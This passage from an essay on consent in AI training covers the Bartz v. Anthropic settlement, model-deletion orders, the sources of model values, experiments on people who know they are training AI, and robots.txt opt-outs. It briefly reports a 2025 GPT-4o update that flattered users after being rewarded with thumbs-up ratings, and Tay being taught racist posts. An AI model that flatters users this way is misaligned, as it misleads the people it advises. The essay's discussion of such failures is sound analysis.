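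Developers who took material without permission also have a motive to hide it. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a case authors brought against Anthropic, describes a spreadsheet showing what the company had used to train various models. Anthropic gave the spreadsheet to the authors' lawyers and later took it back. So a lack of consent can make a model harder to check, though a developer can also keep its licensed data secret.

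### Using the results of a crime

Doctors have argued for decades about whether they may use knowledge obtained by wronging people. Kristine Moe, a journalist, wrote about the Dachau figures in *Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?* (1984), before Berger discredited them. She found at least 45 research articles that drew on Nazi experiments, mostly on hypothermia. One scientist, John Hayward, used the figures to work out how long survival suits would protect people in cold water. He told Moe he would rather not have used them, but that no other data existed or ever would in an ethical world. Moe concluded that scientists could use such data if they had a strong reason and openly condemned how the doctors had obtained it.

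Nobody doubts the accuracy of the anatomical atlas by Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna. In 1998 a university inquiry found that the institute had received at least 1,377 bodies of executed people, and some of them probably appear in the atlas. The atlas went out of print in the 1990s, but some nerve surgeons still consult its paintings because they find nothing else as clear. In 2017 Joseph Polak, a rabbi who had survived the Holocaust as a child, advised that surgeons may use the atlas to help a patient, provided they disclose its origin.

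The case of Henrietta Lacks is closer to AI training. In 1951 a doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from her cervical tumour without asking her, as doctors commonly did then. She died that year, but the cells, which researchers call HeLa, have multiplied in laboratories ever since. They helped scientists test the polio vaccine, and companies still sell them. Her family heard about them only in the 1970s. In 2013 scientists published the cells' genome, which can reveal genetic information about her descendants, without asking the family. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed to restrict access to the genome and gave relatives a say in who could see it. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells HeLa products, for unjust enrichment. The company settled in 2023 on confidential terms.

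Taking the cells probably did Lacks little physical harm, and it benefited other people enormously. Her family resented that others had profited and that nobody had told them, and the novelist could make much the same complaint.

### Applying the objections to a trained model

Copying a novel is far less serious than freezing a prisoner to death, but the arguments people made about using data from the Dachau experiments can still apply to lesser wrongs. They apply to AI only if training without permission wrongs someone, which many people deny.

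Some critics of the Nazi data say that anyone who uses it becomes complicit. But a doctor who cites the Dachau figures today can't contribute to experiments that ended in 1943, so the charge makes sense only if citing them expresses approval. The charge fits AI better, because developers are still copying data and subscriptions help pay for future scraping. Still, each subscriber contributes very little, and a student who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis is hardly an accomplice. A government that buys the service for every school has more influence over the developer, and therefore more responsibility.

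Another objection is that using the results encourages people to commit the same wrong again. This objection is weak for Dachau, since nobody is waiting to see whether journals cite Rascher's results before running similar experiments. It is the best objection to using an AI model, because developers train new models all the time and can see whether their competitors kept what they took. But a large enough penalty would also discourage them, without depriving the student of the answer about photosynthesis.

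People also object that using the data shows disrespect to the victims. Surgeons can't ask the people in Pernkopf's atlas, so they tell patients and colleagues where the atlas came from. Developers can likewise publish a list of the books in the corpus. But developers can also ask most living writers what they want, so they have less excuse for guessing what would show respect. Writers don't all want the same thing. One reader of Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, described a relative who was happy to have Claude draw on their scholarly books and happy to be paid for the piracy, so withdrawing the model wouldn't show that scholar any respect.

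In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argues that even innocent people can owe compensation, up to the amount they gained, to the victims of a wrong that benefited them. He is concerned more with what such people owe than with whether they may use the proceeds. Suppose a woman learns that her grandfather stole a painting she inherited. The usual objection to making her pay is that she did nothing wrong and never asked for the benefit. Butt answers that someone who sincerely condemns the theft shouldn't be content to keep its proceeds while the victim goes without.

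A developer that knowingly downloaded pirated books isn't in her position, because it took the books itself. Butt's argument matters more for a start-up that builds a reading tutor on a free model and later learns that someone else trained the model on pirated books. The start-up may owe the authors something, but it would struggle to work out how much, since its gain comes from a vast number of documents. If a $1 billion fund paid equally for a billion documents, it would pay $1 for each. A forum poster with 99 posts would get $99, less the cost of finding the poster.

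### What the court in Bartz v. Anthropic decided

In the authors' case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million copies of books from the pirate site LibGen and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought many of them, but according to the *Order on Fair Use*, it preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 Anthropic briefly asked publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse and turned to buying used print copies.

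Alsup judged each copy by what Anthropic did with it. He found the training "exceedingly transformative", even assuming the models had memorised the authors' books, because no user had received an infringing passage. But Anthropic kept pirated books it had decided never to train on, so he treated the library as a separate, unjustified use. He doubted that piracy could be lawful even if a company trained on the copies immediately and then deleted them. Moe would have asked whether there was another way to get the material, and Alsup gave that question a good deal of weight.

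Rights holders think Alsup was too lenient on AI training. The three authors who sued had argued that models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup assumed that this was true and replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. The comparison is weak, because models can write far more books than schoolchildren can, and far faster. The Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rights holders, complains in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that he glossed over the harm to authors' markets. His ruling on training applies only to the three authors, because he let them represent other rights holders only on the piracy.

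Anthropic settled before a jury could set damages for the piracy. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín signed on 20 July, notes that the settlement's $3,000 a book is four times the $750 statutory minimum. The maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies.

Some authors asked the judge to make Anthropic delete its models, name its sources in Claude's answers, pay for licences, or stop training on scanned books. She refused because these requests went beyond what the authors could obtain under the settlement. Anthropic stated that nothing from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both collections, so by Anthropic's account,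 it never released those models commercially. If Anthropic's statement is true, deleting Claude would have punished the company without removing anything learned from those copies.

Neither that statement nor the settlement covers Books3, where the novelist's book is. The novelist gets paid only if Anthropic also downloaded the book from one of the other two sites.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the court did and made companies delete what they learned from the data they took, along with the data itself. Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review one another's work, traces the remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The order required the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it, even in part.

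Everalbum, a photo storage app, received a similar order in 2021. According to the FTC, it told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on, but it switched it on automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC made it delete those photos, along with the models it had developed from users' pictures. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He added that the commission had previously let offenders keep such technology. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*, Amazon's security camera company, Ring, later had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

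The FTC now seems less keen on ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without a fine. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that the agency had no power to fine a first offence of this kind. The settlement also didn't require Clarifai to delete anything, according to Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*. On the day the FTC announced the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletion as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

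Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them. It confirmed this in April to the FTC and to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, so this is close to what Butt would ask of someone who has benefited from another's wrong. But the deletion came 12 years late, and the people whose faces Clarifai had used to train its software got nothing for it.

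Deleting a model can be far out of proportion to the wrong it corrects. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argued in *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, and Wilf-Townsend (2025) wants courts and agencies to weigh proportionality before they order it. In the novelist's case, a novel of 100,000 words is about 135,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 74 million of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Destroying a model with millions of users to remove that trace would be absurd. It would be much less absurd if the developer had pirated a large part of the corpus, or had built a single-purpose model mainly from photos it had promised to delete.

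Deletion can also fail to remove the gains from wrongfully obtained data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026), Christina Lee compares deletion with the rule that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court. A judge may exclude a genuine diary because the police broke into a house to get it, but that doesn't make the diary false. But Lee points out that many parties handle an AI system. If other companies have already built products on a model, they may keep much of the gain after an order against its developer.

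### Who gets repaid, and with what

The Anthropic settlement shows that a large payment can fall far short of repaying everyone who lost out. The first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, went out in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The remaining 30% or so depends on a final deposit from Anthropic, due within 30 days of the company's stock market listing that month. By default, an author whose publisher still holds the rights gets half. If the novelist qualified on those terms, the first payment would be about $1,100.

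Many authors think the publishers' half should be theirs. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, stands to receive about $21 million. A publisher that edited a book and still sells it lost something to piracy, so a share is defensible. The share is harder to defend as compensation for using the book without the author's consent, because the publisher didn't suffer that wrong.

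Authors get nothing from the settlement if their books were not registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time, although they keep the right to sue. Registration affects what damages an author can claim in court, so there was a legal reason to exclude unregistered books. Registration makes no moral difference, because Anthropic took registered and unregistered books from the same pirate sites. In some cases the publisher had failed to register the book. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for the loss.

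The high claim rate doesn't show that authors now approve of what happened, since people can accept the money and still object. Owners of about 40,000 listed books neither claimed nor opted out, and the settlement binds them too. Anthropic's release from liability therefore rests partly on the same kind of silence that makes default training settings so hard to defend. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own lawsuits.

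If Anthropic has destroyed the pirated copy and the novelist has freely accepted a fair sum, the novelist has little reason left to complain about how the company acquired the book. But the settlement covers only past copying and training, so authors can still sue over what Claude produces or over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onward. A developer that wants the novelist's consent to train its next model on the novel still has to ask for it.

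$99 would be a poor remedy for the forum poster, and paying the platform again would be worse. Credit and access to the model would suit someone who wrote to help strangers. A developer usually can't tell which posts shaped a particular answer, but it could name the forum among its sources and let the forum's members use the model for free. The Lacks family's agreement over the genome is a useful precedent because it gave them recognition and some control, but no money. However, it came 62 years after a doctor took the cells, too late for Henrietta Lacks herself to accept or refuse it.

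Money and credit do little for the chatbot user whose remarks about the sister went into a model without valid consent, and naming the user as a source would make things worse. The useful remedy is for the company to delete its copies of the remarks and retire the model. The sister has at least as strong a claim to this remedy as the user. But it conflicts with publishing the model's weights, the most generous form of shared access, because nobody can retire a model that strangers have already downloaded.

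## Does it matter to a model's values whether people agreed to supply them?

A test can settle the right spark plug gap for a Honda, but not whether an assistant should discuss assisted dying neutrally or steer people away from it. So who supplied the training material, and whether they agreed to supply it, seems to matter more for a model's values than for its factual knowledge.

### Where the values come from

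A model's values are its settled tendencies on questions like that one: what it recommends, what it refuses, and whose side it tends to take in a family quarrel. A model gets its first values from pretraining. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, argue that a model absorbs whatever values are implicit in its raw text and ends up as a mixture of all the authors in the corpus, "willing or unwilling". The novelist's 2009 book slightly affects how the model describes a marriage, and the forum poster's answers slightly affect how it treats beginners, though nobody asked either of them.

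Post-training can then change these values a good deal without any change to the corpus. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. Models with only pretraining answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models that OpenAI had post-trained with human feedback answered more like liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Those models are old, but developers still train in the same two stages.

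*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, to rank a model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings, then adjusted the first to produce answers that the second scored highly. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They knew what the work was for and were paid for it, so they come closest to having consented. But OpenAI wrote their instructions and preferred applicants whose judgements matched its own researchers', so the rankings were only partly their own opinions.

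Accepting pay for work doesn't always mean consenting to it, either. Sabrina, a data worker in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, said that nobody should take her continuing to do the work as consent. Another worker, Falen, labels distressing mental health material, and her company lets her exchange a session that is too hard for an easier one. Her agreement to do a particular session means more because she can refuse it.

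Users supply values too, usually without realising it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly by rewarding answers that users had given a thumbs up. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that this reward had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. A user who gave a thumbs up to kind words about a bad knee didn't intend to make the model flatter everyone.

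Developers also write principles down. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model revises its own answers to fit a list of principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits them better. These judgments replace many of the human ratings. Written principles are the most deliberate source of a model's values, and a few employees decide what they contain, with some outside advice.

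### Does influence need authorisation?

The argument from consent is that an assistant advising a billion people influences what they believe and how they treat one another, and that influence on this scale needs authorisation. The people whose words the assistant was trained on gave none, so, on this argument, it should not advise anyone on how to live.

The claim that influence needs authorisation is doubtful. Benjamin Spock's book on baby care sold tens of millions of copies and changed how a generation of parents behaved, and nobody thinks he needed the public's approval first. Parents could ignore his advice, just as users can ignore a chatbot, which can't fine or arrest anyone. Philosophers who write about legitimacy mostly have states in mind. They disagree over whether it chiefly justifies a right to give commands or the use of force (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political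 Legitimacy*, 2010), but an assistant does neither.

Still, Spock's readers could choose competing books, and they could see his opinions on the page. An assistant can favor the same view in a hundred million private conversations without any one user noticing. Some of the people it advises never chose it, such as a pupil whose school requires it or a patient whose clinic uses it to answer messages. For them, the comparison with government is reasonable, if imperfect.

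### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Political philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether power needs the consent of the people under it. Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government*, held that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Since hardly anyone formally agrees to be governed, he also accepted tacit consent, which a man gives by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week, or merely traveling on its roads. By that standard, an AI company could claim the consent of anyone who had ever used its assistant, and perhaps of anyone who had posted on the open web.

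Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that people consent tacitly only when they think the matter depends on their choice. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages can't choose to leave his country. Hume compares him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who must now obey the captain or jump into the sea. By Hume's test, the forum poster didn't consent either, because in 2014 he or she knew of no choice about AI training.

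Hume thought that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws comes closest to giving real tacit consent. An adult who compares AI assistants, reads their published principles and picks one is rather like that foreigner. But this person consents as a user, and may not have written any of the text the models were trained on.

Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but denied that it had existed often enough to be the only one. He instead justified government by the benefits of having one at all. Dietrich, in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, replies on Locke's behalf that Hume has shown only that hardly any state meets the standard of consent, and that this doesn't make the standard wrong. Critics of AI could similarly argue that perhaps no assistant now in use has any right to its influence.

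A. John Simmons thinks a state can do more good than harm and still lack authority over a particular person, because that authority requires the person's actual consent. On this view, even if ChatGPT greatly benefited the world, OpenAI would have no authority over a pupil who never agreed to use it.

But Simmons's definition of consent also undermines the argument about contributors. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* explains that to consent is to give someone a special right to act in an area where normally only the consenter is free to act. The novelist has the right to let a company copy the novel, but not the right to permit or forbid what an assistant tells a stranger whose father is dying.

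In a state, the people who might consent to the laws are the people who must live under them. With AI, the people who contribute training data and the people who use the model can be different. A farmer whose language has few web pages may ask an assistant for advice every day without having contributed anything to it, while a novelist who died in 2010 may have contributed a great deal and will never use it. The argument from consent requires authorisation from the contributors, but the people with a claim to give or refuse it are those the assistant advises.

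### Values that people could accept

If actual consent is so rare, the next best thing may be to ask what people could agree to. Kant accepted Hume's point that states often begin in violence, and used the social contract as a test by which a law is acceptable only if everyone could have consented to it. John Rawls asked whether reasonable citizens who disagree about religion and morals could all endorse the essentials of their constitution.

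The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, applied this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. People will go on disagreeing about what the true morality is, and would reasonably resent having someone else's version imposed on them. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for existing agreement across cultures, perhaps on human rights. The second, taken from Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method.

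This works fairly well for assisted dying. A Catholic and a secular humanist might both accept an assistant that explains the law, describes palliative care and sets out the arguments, since each would much prefer it to one that pushed the other's view. But a Catholic who thinks assisted dying is killing may not regard neutrality about it as neutral, and may object to it as most people would object to an assistant that was neutral about murder.

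Simmons objects more generally that people who could have agreed to something haven't thereby agreed to it. This objection is strongest when a developer decides alone what reasonable people would accept. Other philosophers therefore hold that a decision is legitimate only if everyone it concerns could take an equal part in making it. A fair procedure may still produce a bad rule, as elections often do, but the losers can at least see that their views counted for as much as anyone's.

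### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic tried such a procedure in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and invited them to propose rules for an AI assistant and vote on one another's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

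The researchers kept statements that had wide support across the different opinion groups, merged duplicates and reworded the results as principles. They left out statements the groups disagreed on, including one that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. About half of the finished list overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, and the list gave more weight to objectivity and accessibility.

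The researchers then post-trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, so using the public's principles did not measurably reduce quality, at least in a small model. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as age and disability, while the two models expressed similar political opinions.

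The exercise was a modest source of authority, partly because every participant was American and many users aren't. That matters more than the ratio of users to participants, since a careful sample can represent a large population quite accurately. If 1,000 participants settled the values of an assistant with a billion users, each would decide for a million people. Hume complained about a much smaller ratio when he wrote that a majority of 700 men had settled the English revolution of 1688 for nearly ten million people, or about 14,000 for each man.

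It matters even more that the public had no power over the outcome. Anthropic chose the question, helped to edit the answers and was free to ignore them. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. That is a useful consultation, and more than most developers had done, but nobody would call a parliament sovereign if the king adopted one of its laws. (Whether an assembly could also give permission for the use of people's data is a separate question.)

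### Helping to build values one rejects

Some contributors may object less to the copying than to the result. Suppose a Catholic novelist who has campaigned against assisted dying for thirty years learns that an assistant trained on one of their novels will explain how to apply for an assisted death. Payment wouldn't resolve this objection, because the novelist doesn't want to be paid for contributing to such answers. Taxpayers also help fund policies they hate, but unlike an AI company, a government can justify this by citing a law and an election.

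The novelist's complaint is real but rather weak, similar to one a carpenter might have on finding one of his chairs in the waiting room of a clinic he disapproves of. The book mostly taught the model how English sentences follow one another, and the developer could have post-trained the same model to refuse the subject.

The problem is much more serious for a paid rater with the same beliefs. If her instructions tell her to prefer the neutral answer, the company is using her moral judgement to teach the model a value she rejects. She should be able to skip such questions without losing pay, as Falen can skip a distressing session. But if she skips them, the company gets answers only from raters who don't share her view, and the model moves further from it. It is therefore hard for an objector to avoid teaching a value she rejects and still influence the model.

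### People behave differently when they know

People who are asked for consent learn that they are training an AI, and this can change what they do. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have studied this change using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but people often reject low offers because they find them insulting.

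In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people online to respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. About half of them learned that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. That half rejected more of the offers of $3 or less. The reported test statistic implies a fairly small difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 339 people, the difference was about 0.62 for people who expected to face the AI themselves and 0.69 for people who knew that only strangers would face it. The gap between those two groups could easily be due to chance, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain the behaviour.

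*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five experiments. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* puts the size of each at roughly 200 to 300 participants. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers suspected a webcam icon on the screen might have made people feel watched, but the effect remained when they removed it. Participants who came back two or three days later kept rejecting low offers, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training anything.

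The 2023 experiments are weak evidence that people will make sacrifices to teach machines fairness, because the sacrifices were tiny. Turning down a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. The motive is also unclear. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version in which nobody would ever meet the AI, and people still rejected more low offers, even though they had nobody to protect. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They rejected low offers even though they could have profited by teaching it to accept them. The researchers think this was intuition more than calculation.

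Another experiment found less evidence of altruism. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), people chose how to divide money, knowing that their choices would train an algorithm that affected later participants. They became more generous only if the algorithm might also harm them. The two experiments used different games, which may explain why their results differ, but this result is still a reason not to count on altruism.

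Those participants had no choice about training. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) gave some people that choice, along with the option of reading how the AI would use their data. Most opted in, and most skipped the details. People who opted in without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about any training, and only those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Since people decided for themselves whether to read, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, a long explanation had about the same effect as a short one and held people's attention for about as long, which suggests that short consent forms may be enough.

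If these results carry over to chatbots, a consent notice will change the data if people read it, but hardly at all if nobody does. Treiman and colleagues treat the change as a problem that developers need to record and allow for, and for some purposes it clearly is. Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car in St. Louis, where drivers often run yellow lights. If drivers behave perfectly because they know they are training the car, it will not learn to predict how other drivers behave.

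A self-driving car needs data on how people actually behave, but an assistant's values are supposed to be ones that people would endorse. Choices people make knowing that a machine will copy them may well be better data for that purpose, because they come closer to the reflective endorsement that Gabriel asks for. But they may also be much worse. In 2016, Twitter users who knew that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversation taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

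### When only some people say yes

Requiring consent also changes the data by excluding the writing of people who refuse. Suppose that 1,000 people each write one document about a moral question on which they are evenly split. If 30% of one side and 10% of the other let a developer use their writing, the developer receives 150 documents from the first side and 50 from the second. The first side then supplies 75% of the corpus, although it includes only half of the writers.

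The ratio of the two sides in the corpus equals the ratio of their numbers in the population multiplied by the ratio of their consent rates. Here one side is three times as willing, so an even split in the population becomes three to one in the corpus. If the more willing side had been only a quarter of the population, the corpus would have been evenly split, and a developer looking at it would have seen no sign of a problem.

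Willingness to consent is probably correlated with people's other opinions. In Loakman and Lin's survey, AI practitioners were far more likely than the public to accept training without explicit consent. If practitioners are also more likely to consent when asked, an opt-in corpus will overrepresent the industry's views.

The developer could try to correct the imbalance by counting each document from the reluctant side three times. That works only if the developer knows how many people on each side refused, and people who refuse rarely explain their views first. The 50 who agreed must also think like the 450 who didn't. But the people who most distrust AI companies have refused, so the model would learn the reluctant side's opinions from its most trusting members.

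An opt-out system distorts the corpus less because more people stay in. If 95% of one side and 85% of the other remained, the split would be about 53 to 47. This is a point in favour of opt-outs, though it comes from the same inertia that makes them poor evidence of agreement. The existing web isn't evenly balanced either. Nobody chose its weighting, which gives someone who posts forty times a day more influence than a thousand people who never post.

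### Whose agreement counts

Contributors' consent is not enough to give a developer standing. Even if every author in a corpus had agreed to the use of their work, that would be no reason to prefer the public's list of principles to Anthropic's, or either list to one written by a tobacco company.

Consent is not necessary either. A developer could train a model only on books whose authors died before 1900 and so could not be asked. Some of the values in those books would be dreadful, and the developer would have to change them, but it could do that by a procedure as fair as any other. The developer would owe the model's users an explanation and some way to influence the model.

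Consent matters more when a company uses people's judgements as evidence of what they value. Someone who doesn't know that a thumbs up trains the model may click it only to say thanks. A rater who can't refuse a question may give whatever answer keeps their job. In both cases, the company learns less about what people value than it thinks. Getting meaningful consent would improve the evidence as well as respect the person.

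People who can easily switch to another assistant have at least some of the freedom of Hume's foreigner, who chooses to settle in a country knowing its laws, but a pupil whose school requires a particular assistant doesn't. Because the school has made the choice for the pupil, it should be able to tell parents which principles the assistant follows and who wrote them, and to offer another way of doing the homework.

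## Can individual permission work for the whole web?

A school can write to every parent for permission, but a developer that wanted permission for everything in a web corpus would have to find millions of people who signed their work with a nickname or didn't sign it. Engineers, publishers and lawyers have therefore looked for ways to collect people's answers without contacting each person.

These methods can fail in four ways. They may reach someone other than the person who made the work, or leave no room for an answer such as "yes, but no imitations". Developers may ignore the answer. The methods may also take so much money or time that few people use them.

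| Method | Who answers | More than yes or no? | Do developers obey? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site's operator | By crawler and folder | Some do, many don't | Almost nothing |
| Newer web standards | Usually the operator | A few uses, sometimes a price | Voluntary so far | Low |
| Opt-out registries | The rights holder, if they know of it | Rarely | Only those that check | High for the creator |
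| Statements in books | The author or publisher | Yes, in words | Unclear | Almost nothing |
| Paid licences | Usually a publisher or platform | Yes | A court can enforce them | High |
| Opt-in platforms | The contributor | Yes | Depends on the platform's terms | High per document |

### robots.txt

The file robots.txt dates from 1994, when people worried that crawlers would overload small websites. In it, a site's operator names a crawler and lists the folders it should not visit. Hardly anyone used the file against AI companies until 2023, when OpenAI announced that site owners could block its training crawler, GPTBot.

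*Consent in Crisis* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to popular training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, sites closed off more than 5% of the text in one of these datasets, and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025, as did 25.2% of the top thousand sites and 34.2% of news outlets.

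Few smaller companies block training crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) report that they checked the files of 569 start-up websites on 7 October 2026. They found that 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, while 82.1% named no AI crawler at all. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, and the firms they studied want strangers to find them. Many of these firms may be glad to be in a training corpus, but when a file doesn't mention AI, nobody can tell from it whether the firm welcomes training or never thought about it.

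Whether a crawler obeys robots.txt depends a great deal on who runs it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied a busy university website whose robots.txt file changed every two weeks. When the file banned most crawlers from every page, a crawler scored 1 if it requested only robots.txt itself, as GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot did. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0.03. AI data scrapers as a group averaged 0.77, and crawlers that gather pages for AI search averaged 0.35. Of the 47 crawlers in that part of the experiment, 15 never opened the file. The scores come from one website and leave out crawlers that disguise themselves.

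Under a partial ban, where the file left one folder open and closed the rest, AI search crawlers did better than under the full ban, averaging 0.67, but AI data scrapers did worse, at 0.35. ClaudeBot followed the rules, while GPTBot scored only 0.31. Blocking GPTBot also doesn't block OpenAI's separate crawler, which fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a company that trains on its users' chats could pick up the page's text from those chats.

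### Newer signals

With robots.txt, a website operator can tell a crawler to stay out but can't say what a company may do with a page it has already copied. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this problem. Progress has been slow. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the history on IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. It removed contentious terms in March and got little done between meetings, according to minutes from IETF (2026).

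The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) covers two uses, search and the training of generative models. The operator can allow or disallow each use or leave it open, and if two statements conflict, the stricter applies. The novelist's publisher could therefore allow search and refuse training, but it couldn't allow training for a medical research model and refuse it for one that writes novels. The group hasn't yet agreed on the draft, which leaves developers free to decide whether to follow a preference.

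Meanwhile, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late October 2026 that they support a simpler signal. The signal, proposed by an Anthropic employee in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley), is one entry in robots.txt that means "no AI training", so that website operators needn't keep a list of every company's crawler. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and expects to implement it "in the coming months". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that the other companies have different timetables and that publishers still have to rely on each company's word. Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complains that the companies said too little about how their signal relates to the unfinished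 standard and to disputes over competition in search.

The same entry will also mean different things to different companies. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply it to "grounding", when its Gemini models look up pages to support an answer. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop honouring the older tags that sites have used to refuse training. It will then treat operators who refused years ago and haven't looked at their settings since as if they had never refused. Companies should keep honouring earlier refusals when they change their file formats.

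Really Simple Licensing, a standard from a group of publishers and web companies, lets a site offer its pages free, in return for credit, or for a fee each time a company crawls them or uses them in an answer. Its first full version came out in December 2025. The standard gives sites far more options than yes or no, but no major AI developer had agreed to it at its launch. *terms.txt* (2026), a rival proposal for consent and payment, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". New formats also spread slowly. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare introduced Content-Signal lines, another way to state preferences about AI. In October 2026 only 26 of the 569 start-ups that Mehri and colleagues examined had added them.

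### Why a website's signal is not its authors' consent

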